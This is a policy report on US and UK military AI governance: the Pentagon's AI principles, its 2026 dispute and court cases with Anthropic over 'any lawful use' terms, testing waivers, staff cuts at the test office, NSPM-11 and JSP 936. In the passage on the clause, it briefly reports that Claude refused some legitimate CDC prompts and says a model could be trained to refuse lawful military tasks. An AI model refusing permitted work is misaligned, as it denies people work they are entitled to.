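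This change brought Maven closer to the "reliable" principle, which calls for well-defined uses and testing. However, the officials described the problem as a lack of control over suppliers. Maven's early contracts did not include requirements derived from the principles, so the program had not failed to meet any.

The Army did reject a proposal for AI to help crews of its planned XM-30 combat vehicle find targets, but the reason was price. The license would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle each year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The case shows that an office can turn down military AI and discuss the decision with auditors, but not whether the software was reliable or fair.

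Several things could explain why no clearer case is public. The requirements may never have reached the program, as the four responses in GAO's survey suggest. Or they may have worked early, with engineers fixing a biased dataset or an unreliable model before anyone had to stop the project. A failure might also leave no useful record. GAO found that the Pentagon did not require offices to collect lessons from AI acquisitions, including discontinued ones. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency, retired a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. They did not document the lessons, although the department had similar projects under way.

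Classification could hide other cases. The full Maven evaluation is secret, and DoD OIG (2026) states that no redacted version is available. GAO chose the Pentagon projects for its April 2026 audit from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. A finding that a targeting model performed badly could reveal a weakness to an enemy, so the Pentagon would have good reason to keep it secret. The lack of public cases is weak evidence about AI weapons and intelligence systems.

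Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the whole portfolio. The Pentagon also uses AI for office work and maintenance, where stopping a project would often reveal little to an enemy. If it had stopped even one in 20 of its 378 reported use cases (about 19) for failing such a requirement, it would be somewhat surprising if none had become public. There could still be a few such cases, or many small corrections that nobody announced.

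In June 2026 the inspector general opened a review, DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), which covers the 2024 evaluation and the classified Maven report. The review's stated objective is to determine the status of open recommendations. It does not include the broader evaluation of AI acquisition that the inspector general postponed in 2024.

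## Who sets the limits when a military buys a frontier model?

A program office can hold a supplier to a requirement only if it is in the contract. The supplier of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, has usually decided what to build before the military asks for it. The supplier's terms of use may also forbid things the military wants to do. In 2026 this led to a public break and two court cases between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

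### Buying a model that already exists

An office that buys a general-purpose model usually can't set its own requirements or improve the training data, as the boat-finding team in the toolkit example could. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former responsible AI chief at the National Security Agency (NSA), describes the US government as a major customer for a technology it did not design and cannot replicate.

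The buyer can still test the model. Cloud companies and the Pentagon evaluate each new version of Claude before approving it for use, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But the Pentagon's binding testing manual doesn't cover those evaluations, because it excludes generative AI.

According to the court's order, Anthropic limits what people do with Claude by training the model to behave in certain ways, running software that detects and sometimes blocks harmful activity, and forbidding some uses by contract. Only the contractual limits depend on the customer's compliance. In the version for national security agencies, the monitoring software could not block anything and Anthropic could not see its results, so the company's limits on military use existed only in the contract.

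### The "any lawful use" clause

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) directing the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*). In it, he also gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

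If a supplier's policy forbids ten uses and the law forbids four of them, the other six restrictions no longer apply to the Pentagon under the clause. Lawyers writing on LexBlog read the strategy as leaving only the usage limits in statute.

"Lawful" is a lower standard than "consistent with Pentagon policy". Staff would still have to follow policies such as Directive 3000.09 and the AI principles. But if a project used a model lawfully and still fell short of the "reliable" principle, the supplier would have no contractual ground to object.

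The clause doesn't change how a model behaves, either. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts, which Anthropic then worked to fix. A military customer with permission for every lawful use could face similar refusals. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), expects the clause to conflict with common commercial safeguards and suggests that companies may need separate products for defense.

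Civilian agencies may adopt similar terms. The law firm Thompson Hine describes a clause proposed by the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. The clause would give the government an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", but it does not define that phrase.

### How the dispute unfolded

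US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for the Pentagon to allow work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the CDAO awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

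That fall, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company agreed to drop most of them but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The two men exchanged draft contract language for three months.

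They also disagreed about a past operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

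On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could work with Anthropic, even on unrelated projects. On 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier or subcontractor from sensitive systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Yet on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest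 contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results, partly because the statutes define the risk differently.

| Subject | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
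| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's control of Claude | The company cannot alter or shut down deployed models | The company shapes each new version through training |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its speech |
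| Advance notice | Anthropic was entitled to it | The need for speed justified later notice |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the exclusion by two votes to one |

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute. It ruled only on the 2018 law, under which the exclusion remains in force. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026).

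On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse notes that the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

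### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's supporters argue that officials answerable to voters should decide, within the law, how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, concedes that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute, objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

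Michael told the court that, in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. He gave the example of drones four minutes away from a base, when a commander would hardly have time to wait for the company to answer.

The Pentagon also has to worry about future versions of Claude. In California, the government's lawyers backed away from the Pentagon's initial claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But as Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority, the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It will need newer models, and Anthropic decides how to train them. A company determined to enforce its limits could train the next version to refuse certain military tasks, without building in a hidden switch.

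### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows more than its customers about how Claude fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not doubts about how the department ran operations. On this view, the ban on lethal autonomous warfare is reasonable in the same way as an aircraft maker's refusal to sell a wing for use above the speeds at which it has tested it.

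Anthropic also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. A customer unhappy with a product's terms can normally stop buying it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought Congress did not intend the 2018 law to target a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she called the designation "a spectacular overreach" during the May hearing.

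The Pentagon's concern about future versions is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. OpenAI and Google also control how they train their next models, and nobody can fully predict those models either. At the same hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models and relied instead on its distrust of the company. That distrust is a good reason to choose another supplier, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the Pentagon was free to do. It is a much weaker reason to forbid defense contractors from dealing with Anthropic on civilian work.

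### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth said in February that many other companies had never raised the same concerns as Anthropic. The news site AI Directory reports that six suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, have since agreed to terms allowing "any lawful purpose". Reports also name Meta, xAI and Palantir. On its face, such a term allows both uses that Anthropic refused, wherever they are lawful.

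A supplier that accepts the clause might still keep technical safeguards. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff. He was criticizing a competitor hours after losing the Pentagon's business, so his remark is poor evidence of how well the safeguard works. Whether the safety layer limits the Pentagon depends on what it blocks and whether the Pentagon can have it removed.

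### The supplier terms of June 2026

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09 also sets terms for AI suppliers. Under the White House text, national security agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can do any of the following to an AI system on which their missions depend, unless the government knows and approves:

- prevent its use;
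- disable or degrade it;
- materially modify it.

This rule concerns what a supplier is *able* to do. A company that runs a model on its own servers can normally cut off a customer or replace the model overnight, so it would have to give up that power or get government approval before using it. The rule on modification also helps testers, because their results apply only to the version they tested.

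Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. Agencies can terminate for default, meaning the supplier broke the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to one year, for instance for testing or an urgent operation, and must report each exception to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't specify whether an agency can renew an exception.

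The administration wants to avoid depending on one company. In its fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House blames the previous policy for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* connected the terms to the Anthropic dispute. The article also links the exceptions to the NSA, which was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

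It is less clear whether a written limit on use would count as misconduct. Nguyen and Horowitz's article and Breaking Defense both describe the termination rule as aimed at companies that restrict government use. But the policies the rule refers to do not mention terms of use, and a written prohibition does not let a company disable anything. Much will depend on the contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense, "I'm waiting to see what that looks like in a clause."

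### British suppliers

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, binds the ministry's own staff, so a supplier that wants to restrict how the ministry uses its model has to negotiate that restriction in the contract. *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, uses an invented product called Raven Assist to show how such a restriction can fail.

A British defense organization urgently buys Raven Assist to sort sensor data for analysts. The supplier forbids its use to select or guide lethal force and reserves the right to suspend the service. Later, a contractor feeds its results into another system, and they become one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer points out that a human made the decision. The supplier replies that it wrote the restriction to keep its product well away from such decisions. Both positions are reasonable,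 because "no lethal targeting" does not specify how indirect a product's role in a targeting decision must be to be allowed.

Hogan Lovells's British lawyers therefore advise suppliers to back up important restrictions with access permissions, audit logs and hard technical limits. These would have given Anthropic a way to detect and stop forbidden uses, which it lacked. But under the White House's June memorandum, an American supplier may not keep the power to block a system already in use unless the government approves.

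### A safeguard or a private veto?

Anthropic's contract was binding, unlike the Pentagon's toolkit, but it was a weak way to enforce an ethical principle because the company could not see how the military used Claude. Anthropic would have learned of a violation only through a leak, a news report or a remark from a contractor.

Anthropic's limits also came from the company's own judgment, not from the Pentagon's principles. Directive 3000.09 permits lethal autonomous weapons that pass senior review, and none of the five principles mentions surveillance. Anthropic could have given up these limits in negotiations, as it did with most of its other restrictions.

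A supplier's limit is easier to justify when it rests on evidence about the product. For example, a contract could rule out autonomous attacks until testers show that the model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target less than once in 10,000 encounters. Showing this would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake, by the formula testers use. Officials would choose the error rate, independent testers would check it, and the restriction would end when the model passed. The supplier would contribute its knowledge of the model but would not make the final decision.

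No such test could settle the dispute over surveillance. Testers could check Anthropic's warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic's larger objection was that surveillance might be legal only because lawmakers had not foreseen what AI can do. An AI company has no special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Nguyen argues that Congress should set this limit. Until it does, the limit depends mainly on how the executive and the courts interpret existing law, and on which companies refuse to sell.

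A company's refusal amounts to a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier. Claude was the first commercial language model authorized for classified networks, which gave Anthropic unusual leverage. The June memorandum directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers. This will reduce any one company's power over military decisions, but it will also make a refusal less useful as a safeguard, because the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a competitor.

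## Which US requirements can be waived or withdrawn?

The Pentagon can replace a supplier that restricts its use of AI, and it can drop many of the limits it has set for itself. How easily it can drop a limit depends on who issued it.

| Type of rule | Examples | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and voluntary tools | Testing guidebooks, the responsible AI toolkit | The office that published them, by editing or deleting a page |
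| Secretary's memorandum | The AI principles of 2020, the AI strategy of January 2026 | The defense secretary, with a new memorandum |
| Directive, instruction or manual | Directive 3000.09, the AI testing manual | Pentagon leaders, by reissuing or canceling it |
| Presidential memorandum | NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security | The president, with a new memorandum |
| Act of Congress | The duty to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 | Congress, with a new act |

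Waiving a requirement is quicker than withdrawing it because a waiver exempts only one project and leaves the rule in force. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered a new board to grant such waivers for AI.

### The Barrier Removal Board

The Department of War's strategy of 9 January, which also introduced the "any lawful use" clause, calls for an "AI-first" force. One of its seven leading projects would develop AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The CDAO must rank further AI projects by speed and impact. Staff must treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", though the strategy doesn't specify which kind of alignment.

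The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board, which meets monthly and can "waive non-statutory requirements". Under that wording, it could excuse a project from the testing manual's rules on withheld data, but not from the live-fire test plans that Title 10 requires. It is less clear whether the board could waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, because Directive 3000.09 reserves that waiver for the deputy secretary and the strategy doesn't specify which document takes precedence.

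Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy doesn't mention compensating controls, meaning safeguards to replace a waived requirement. If the board excused the boat-finding software from an operational test, for example, it could require an analyst to check every photograph for the first three months, but the strategy doesn't oblige it to. The strategy also doesn't set an expiry date for waivers or require the board to publish them.

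There is no known public list of what the board has waived. It may have waived duplicate paperwork or tests that would have found serious faults.

The board's position in the Pentagon is also awkward because the under secretary who runs it is responsible both for removing delays and for some of the checks that cause them. The under secretary is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. According to Holland & Knight, another memorandum of the same day placed the CDAO and the center that manages the Pentagon's test resources in an "innovation ecosystem" led by the under secretary.

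### Testing as a "blocker"

The strategy orders staff to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean removing obstacles to testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, or treating test policies as obstacles themselves. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies the second reading. Hegseth's speech three days later has the same ambiguity. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he described barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting as "operational risks".

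The strategy also directs the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. The testing manual excludes generative AI, so the target does not directly conflict with it, but it does leave less time for the Pentagon's slow security approvals and for tests that no rule requires. In 30 days, testers could run thousands of automated prompts through a new model, but they would hardly have time to also observe ordinary staff using it on realistic missions, fix the problems and retest it.

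Early practice was much slower. Hegseth announced on 12 January that xAI's Grok would join the GenAI.mil platform that month. Grok arrived on 31 August, together with ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Adding a new supplier is harder than updating a model already on the platform, so the delay isn't a fair test of the 30-day target. But it suggests that many practical obstacles remain after a secretary gives an order.

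### A new meaning for "responsible AI"

Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the strategy bans models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers. It gave the CDAO 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", a term it does not define. Hegseth said in his speech, "Gone are the days of equitable AI". He said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws".

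The 2020 "equitable" principle concerned unintended bias, which often has nothing to do with ideology. For example, the boat-finding software's poor results on wooden boats are a reliability problem, whether or not they are called bias. But a team that no longer has to consider equity has less reason to score each type of boat separately, and might never notice the poor results.

The speech did not amend any rule, and all five principles remain in the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 and in the testing manual. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) found no mention of ethical AI use in the strategy and no explicit withdrawal of earlier policy on human control. But the strategy orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. Until someone revises the manual, testers have to consider equity under a secretary who has publicly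 dismissed it, and faulting a system on that ground would take courage.

### Cuts to the test office

Officials can weaken a test requirement by waiving it or by cutting the staff who oversee the tests. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam, so Hegseth could not abolish it by memorandum, but he could cut its staff.

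On 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. The memorandum justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. It said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

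The office had 94 employees before the cuts, 82 of them civilians (The Washington Times, 2025), so the order cut the staff by about half. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts authorized civilian posts instead. Its table adds up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office has regained some of the posts it lost. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to 4 and then 5. An August 2026 letter from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) cites the same audit for a starting figure of 126, but the table does not account for the other 37 posts.

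The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributes this to several factors. Even with fewer programs overall, some remaining staff took on more programs or ones outside their expertise. They also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

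The lawmakers also say that the Pentagon has never produced an analysis to justify the cuts, and that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. A report Congress ordered on how the reorganization affected testing was overdue in May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

However, GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. A former senior official told Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) that equipment was unlikely to become less safe, because the services run the tests and the office mainly provides a second opinion. The official would have been more worried by a change to test standards. Less than eight months later, the January strategy created a board that can waive such standards.

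A second opinion is especially useful for AI because there are few agreed standards for passing a test, and the services disagree about what counts as enough evidence. The office also wrote the manual that turned the principles into test requirements, and it now has fewer people to catch programs that ignore those requirements.

### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, rescinded the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) "and associated guidance" after 19 months. The 2024 memorandum's companion framework banned some uses of AI, identified "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny, and required minimum safeguards, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. EPIC objects that the new memorandum contains no such framework.

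The White House text requires agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each term. Only some of the Pentagon's principles have close counterparts in the text.

| Pentagon principle, 2020 | Closest counterpart in NSPM-11 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Accountability: commanders and agency heads answer for protecting civil liberties and privacy | Focuses on rights, without a general standard of judgment and care |
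| Equitable | A ban on embedding "ideological bias" | Does not address unintended bias |
| Traceable | None | No requirement for auditable methods and data |
| Reliable | Reliability and robustness | Adds performance outside the intended conditions |
| Governable | Controllability and steerability | Requires monitoring and corrective action, without naming a way to switch a system off |

The memorandum did not rescind the Pentagon's principles. It goes further than they do on reliability, because the 2020 reliability principle covers only a system's defined uses. It also orders agencies to test, evaluate, validate and verify their AI. The board presumably cannot set aside a presidential order, so it should have had less freedom since June to leave a system untested. But no outsider can enforce this in court, because the memorandum creates no legal rights against the government.

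It gave agencies until 3 September to produce:

- the update to Directive 3000.09;
- a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, modeled where appropriate on the rules for civilian agencies;
- a classified annex;
- a plan for computing resources that includes an AI test range, if money is available.

By 3 October, agencies also had to produce standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks. Agency heads must review their AI guidance every year.

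No updated directive was publicly known by early December, and it is unclear which of the other documents exist. The test methods go first to two White House officials, and agencies have to publish them only "where appropriate", so the agencies could have met the deadline without the public knowing.

### What Congress has made law

Congress has put few limits on military AI into statute, but it has required a growing number of reports, mainly through the annual defense authorization act. The following duties come from the acts for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes most of them.

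| Act | What the Pentagon must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Brief the defense committees on any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain it | Within 30 days |
| 2025 | Report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers | Every year through 2029 |
| 2026, section 1061 | Notify the committees of each waiver of the directive, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |
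| 2026, section 1533 | Write a common framework for assessing AI models, then assess all major systems | June 2027, then January 2028 |
| 2026, section 1535 | Have a committee of senior officials propose policy for advanced AI | Report due 31 January 2027 |
| 2026, section 1513 | Develop security standards for AI and apply them to contractors | Status update was due 16 June 2026 |
| 2026, section 904 | Request enough money for the test office to do its job | Every year |

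The annual reports could show how many autonomous weapons have passed senior review, which outsiders can't determine. Notices of waivers must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex. But if the Pentagon removed the review from Directive 3000.09, the 2024 act would entitle the committees to an explanation without requiring the Pentagon to restore the review.

Section 1533 comes closest to putting the AI principles into law, because its framework must cover "compliance with ethical principles" as well as performance and testing. Congress set no pass marks, which Basumallik and colleagues find understandable, since fixed figures in a statute could soon be out of date. They are more critical of the scope and of the timetable, since suppliers will release many new models before the first assessments are due in 2028. "Major" systems are those with at least 500 users a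 year inside the Pentagon, so a targeting tool that 40 analysts use on a classified network would not qualify, even if its errors could do great damage.

The fiscal year 2027 bill could go further. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). That version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures for identifying the people who authorize, supervise and end each use of force. A section list from the committee also includes a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

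The Senate version would write a much more detailed policy into law, including the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk, it would require rules on testing and human oversight before the Pentagon prototypes AI for weapons. The current directive allows prototyping without senior review. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to both armed services committees on 6 October, which suggests that Congress had not finished the act by then.

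### Dismantled or renamed?

Observers disagree about whether these changes removed the safeguards. EPIC says they did. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise describes NSPM-11 as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. In contrast, Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats the same memorandum as a turn toward caution, citing its demand for "rigorous" testing. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* also welcomes the order to update military AI policy.

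EPIC and Klare disagree partly because they compare NSPM-11 with different policies. EPIC compares it with Biden's memorandum, which had a detailed framework for protecting rights, while Klare compares it with the Trump administration's own earlier directives, which had far fewer restraints. NSPM-11 can be weaker than Biden's memorandum and still be stricter than the earlier Trump directives.

There is a good case that the engineering requirements have continued. Reliability, monitoring and control all remain in a presidential memorandum, which ranks above the secretary's memorandum that adopted the principles. The strongest evidence of dismantling is that the framework of banned and high-impact uses has no known public replacement, the secretary no longer supports the "equitable" principle, and the office that checks the services' tests is much smaller. A requirement for reliable AI has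 little effect if a board can waive the detailed test rules in private and nobody has time to examine the results.

The standard test methods due in October would be the best evidence of whether the policy is becoming stricter or looser. If they are binding and cover generative AI, the models the Pentagon is now adopting fastest would be tested more strictly than before the changes.

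## What does the UK's directive on dependable AI require?

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its main AI requirements in Joint Service Publication 936. Part 1, the directive, turns the ministry's five AI principles into duties for its staff. It also requires a risk rating for every use of AI, and the rating determines who has to approve the project. Part 2 explains how to assess the risk, but the ministry has not published it.

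Staff had the directive before the public did, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The ministry published version 1.1 that November and has since called it the "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

### Compulsory steps and an "aiming point"

Staff have to carry out every step the directive marks "must". They have to consider steps marked "should" and apply them as far as possible. For example, they must produce separate data sets for training and verifying a model, but collecting the two sets separately is only a "should".

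The directive applies from the first research on a system until its disposal. Its definition of AI is deliberately loose, and its examples range from linear regression to large language models. It covers object detection in surveillance video, planning tools and language models for personnel work, but not search engines, predictive text or office assistants whose output carries little risk. It also covers generative AI and reinforcement learning, which the American testing manual excludes.

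The UK Ministry of Defence softens these obligations in a cover note, which describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. An organization that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The directive also allows "tailoring" when a requirement is impossible for a particular use of AI. The project must then assess and manage the added risk.

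Tailoring works much like a waiver, but without a board or named official to grant it and without an expiry date. The project team is therefore the first to judge what is impossible. The ministry allowed this flexibility because strict rules would have stopped projects until the missing tools existed, but it makes "must" less absolute than it looks. In October 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) still listed mandatory testing among the safeguards the new government should invest in. The directive already makes testing compulsory, but only as internal policy that projects can tailor and the ministry can rewrite.

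The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. It was already discussing a refresh of its responsible AI policy in December 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025).

The directive does not list forbidden systems. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does its job, not on what the job is. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out responsibly, but thinks engineers can usually change the design until people have "meaningful human control". Officials are left to decide case by case how much control is enough, as they are with "appropriate" human judgment in the American directive.

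### From principles to duties

| Principle | What staff must do | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Identify everyone the system affects, and assess the effects on each group in every mode of operation | Whether the benefits outweigh the harms |
| Responsibility | Name who answers for each part of the work, such as the correctness of training data, and show where people exercise control | How much human involvement suits each use |
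| Understanding | Identify the groups that deal with the system, and work out how much each needs to understand | How much is enough |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Analyze data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias, and monitor and reduce any harms that may follow | How much bias is tolerable |
| Reliability | Define the operating context, demonstrate performance, and prepare for unexpected inputs, attacks and failures | The targets and the confidence required |

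Under "understanding", the ministry concedes that a model's individual decisions may be impossible to explain. It relies instead on testing to show how well the system performs and how risky it is overall, which makes the reliability duties especially important.

A hypothetical targeting aid shows how those duties work. The software marks armored vehicles in drone video, and an operator decides whether to attack. The team must first define the operating context, such as daylight flights over open desert. It must also limit the system's behavior by place, time or function. For example, the software might stop marking vehicles when the drone leaves a mapped area.

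Next, the team must set performance targets and demonstrate that the system meets them, with a confidence "commensurate with the risk associated with failure". If the target is correct identification in 99 percent of encounters, the team would need 161 trials without an error for 80 percent confidence, 299 for 95 percent and 459 for 99 percent, by the formula testers use. The directive does not set the confidence level, and the official who owns the risk judges whether the evidence is adequate.

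The team must also define and demonstrate how the software responds to inputs that it wasn't designed for but that are reasonably foreseeable, such as snow or a dirty lens. One acceptable response would be to display a warning and mark nothing. Finally, the team has to analyze likely attacks and failures, and tell the risk owner about any weakness it can't remove.

When AI replaces a person or an older system, the ministry suggests that performance "globally at least equivalent" to the old standard may be enough. For example, if analysts mistake 1 in 200 civilian trucks for military ones, the software would have to do no worse overall. "Globally" seems to allow the software to make more mistakes with some kinds of truck if it makes fewer with others, and the team would need to use its bias analysis to detect this. The comparison also requires a sound measure of human performance. The ministry's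 outside ethics advisers noted that such benchmarks were "not yet effective" for testing a range of performances, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025).

### Data, updates and suppliers

The directive divides data into three sets. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to decide when it is good enough. A separate team uses the third to verify the result. Staff must record where the data came from, and they should maintain the sets independently. Unlike the American manual, the directive doesn't expressly bar developers from seeing the verification data.

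Data should also be relevant, complete, accurate and "balanced", which can mean giving rare cases a larger share of the data than they have in reality. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, a training set of 20,000 vehicles with the same proportions would contain only about 20 ambulances. The targeting aid's developers might add several hundred more so that the model learns to recognize them.

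Verification must cover the whole operating envelope, including its boundaries and realistic rare cases, and show that the system behaves safely outside it. After retraining, testers must check old abilities as well as new ones, because a model can lose one skill while learning another. The targeting aid, for example, might learn to recognize ambulances but start to miss tanks. The system must also be demonstrated again after a substantial change to the equipment that runs the model, such as a new processor. Once a system is in use, staff must monitor its performance and surroundings at an "appropriate rate".

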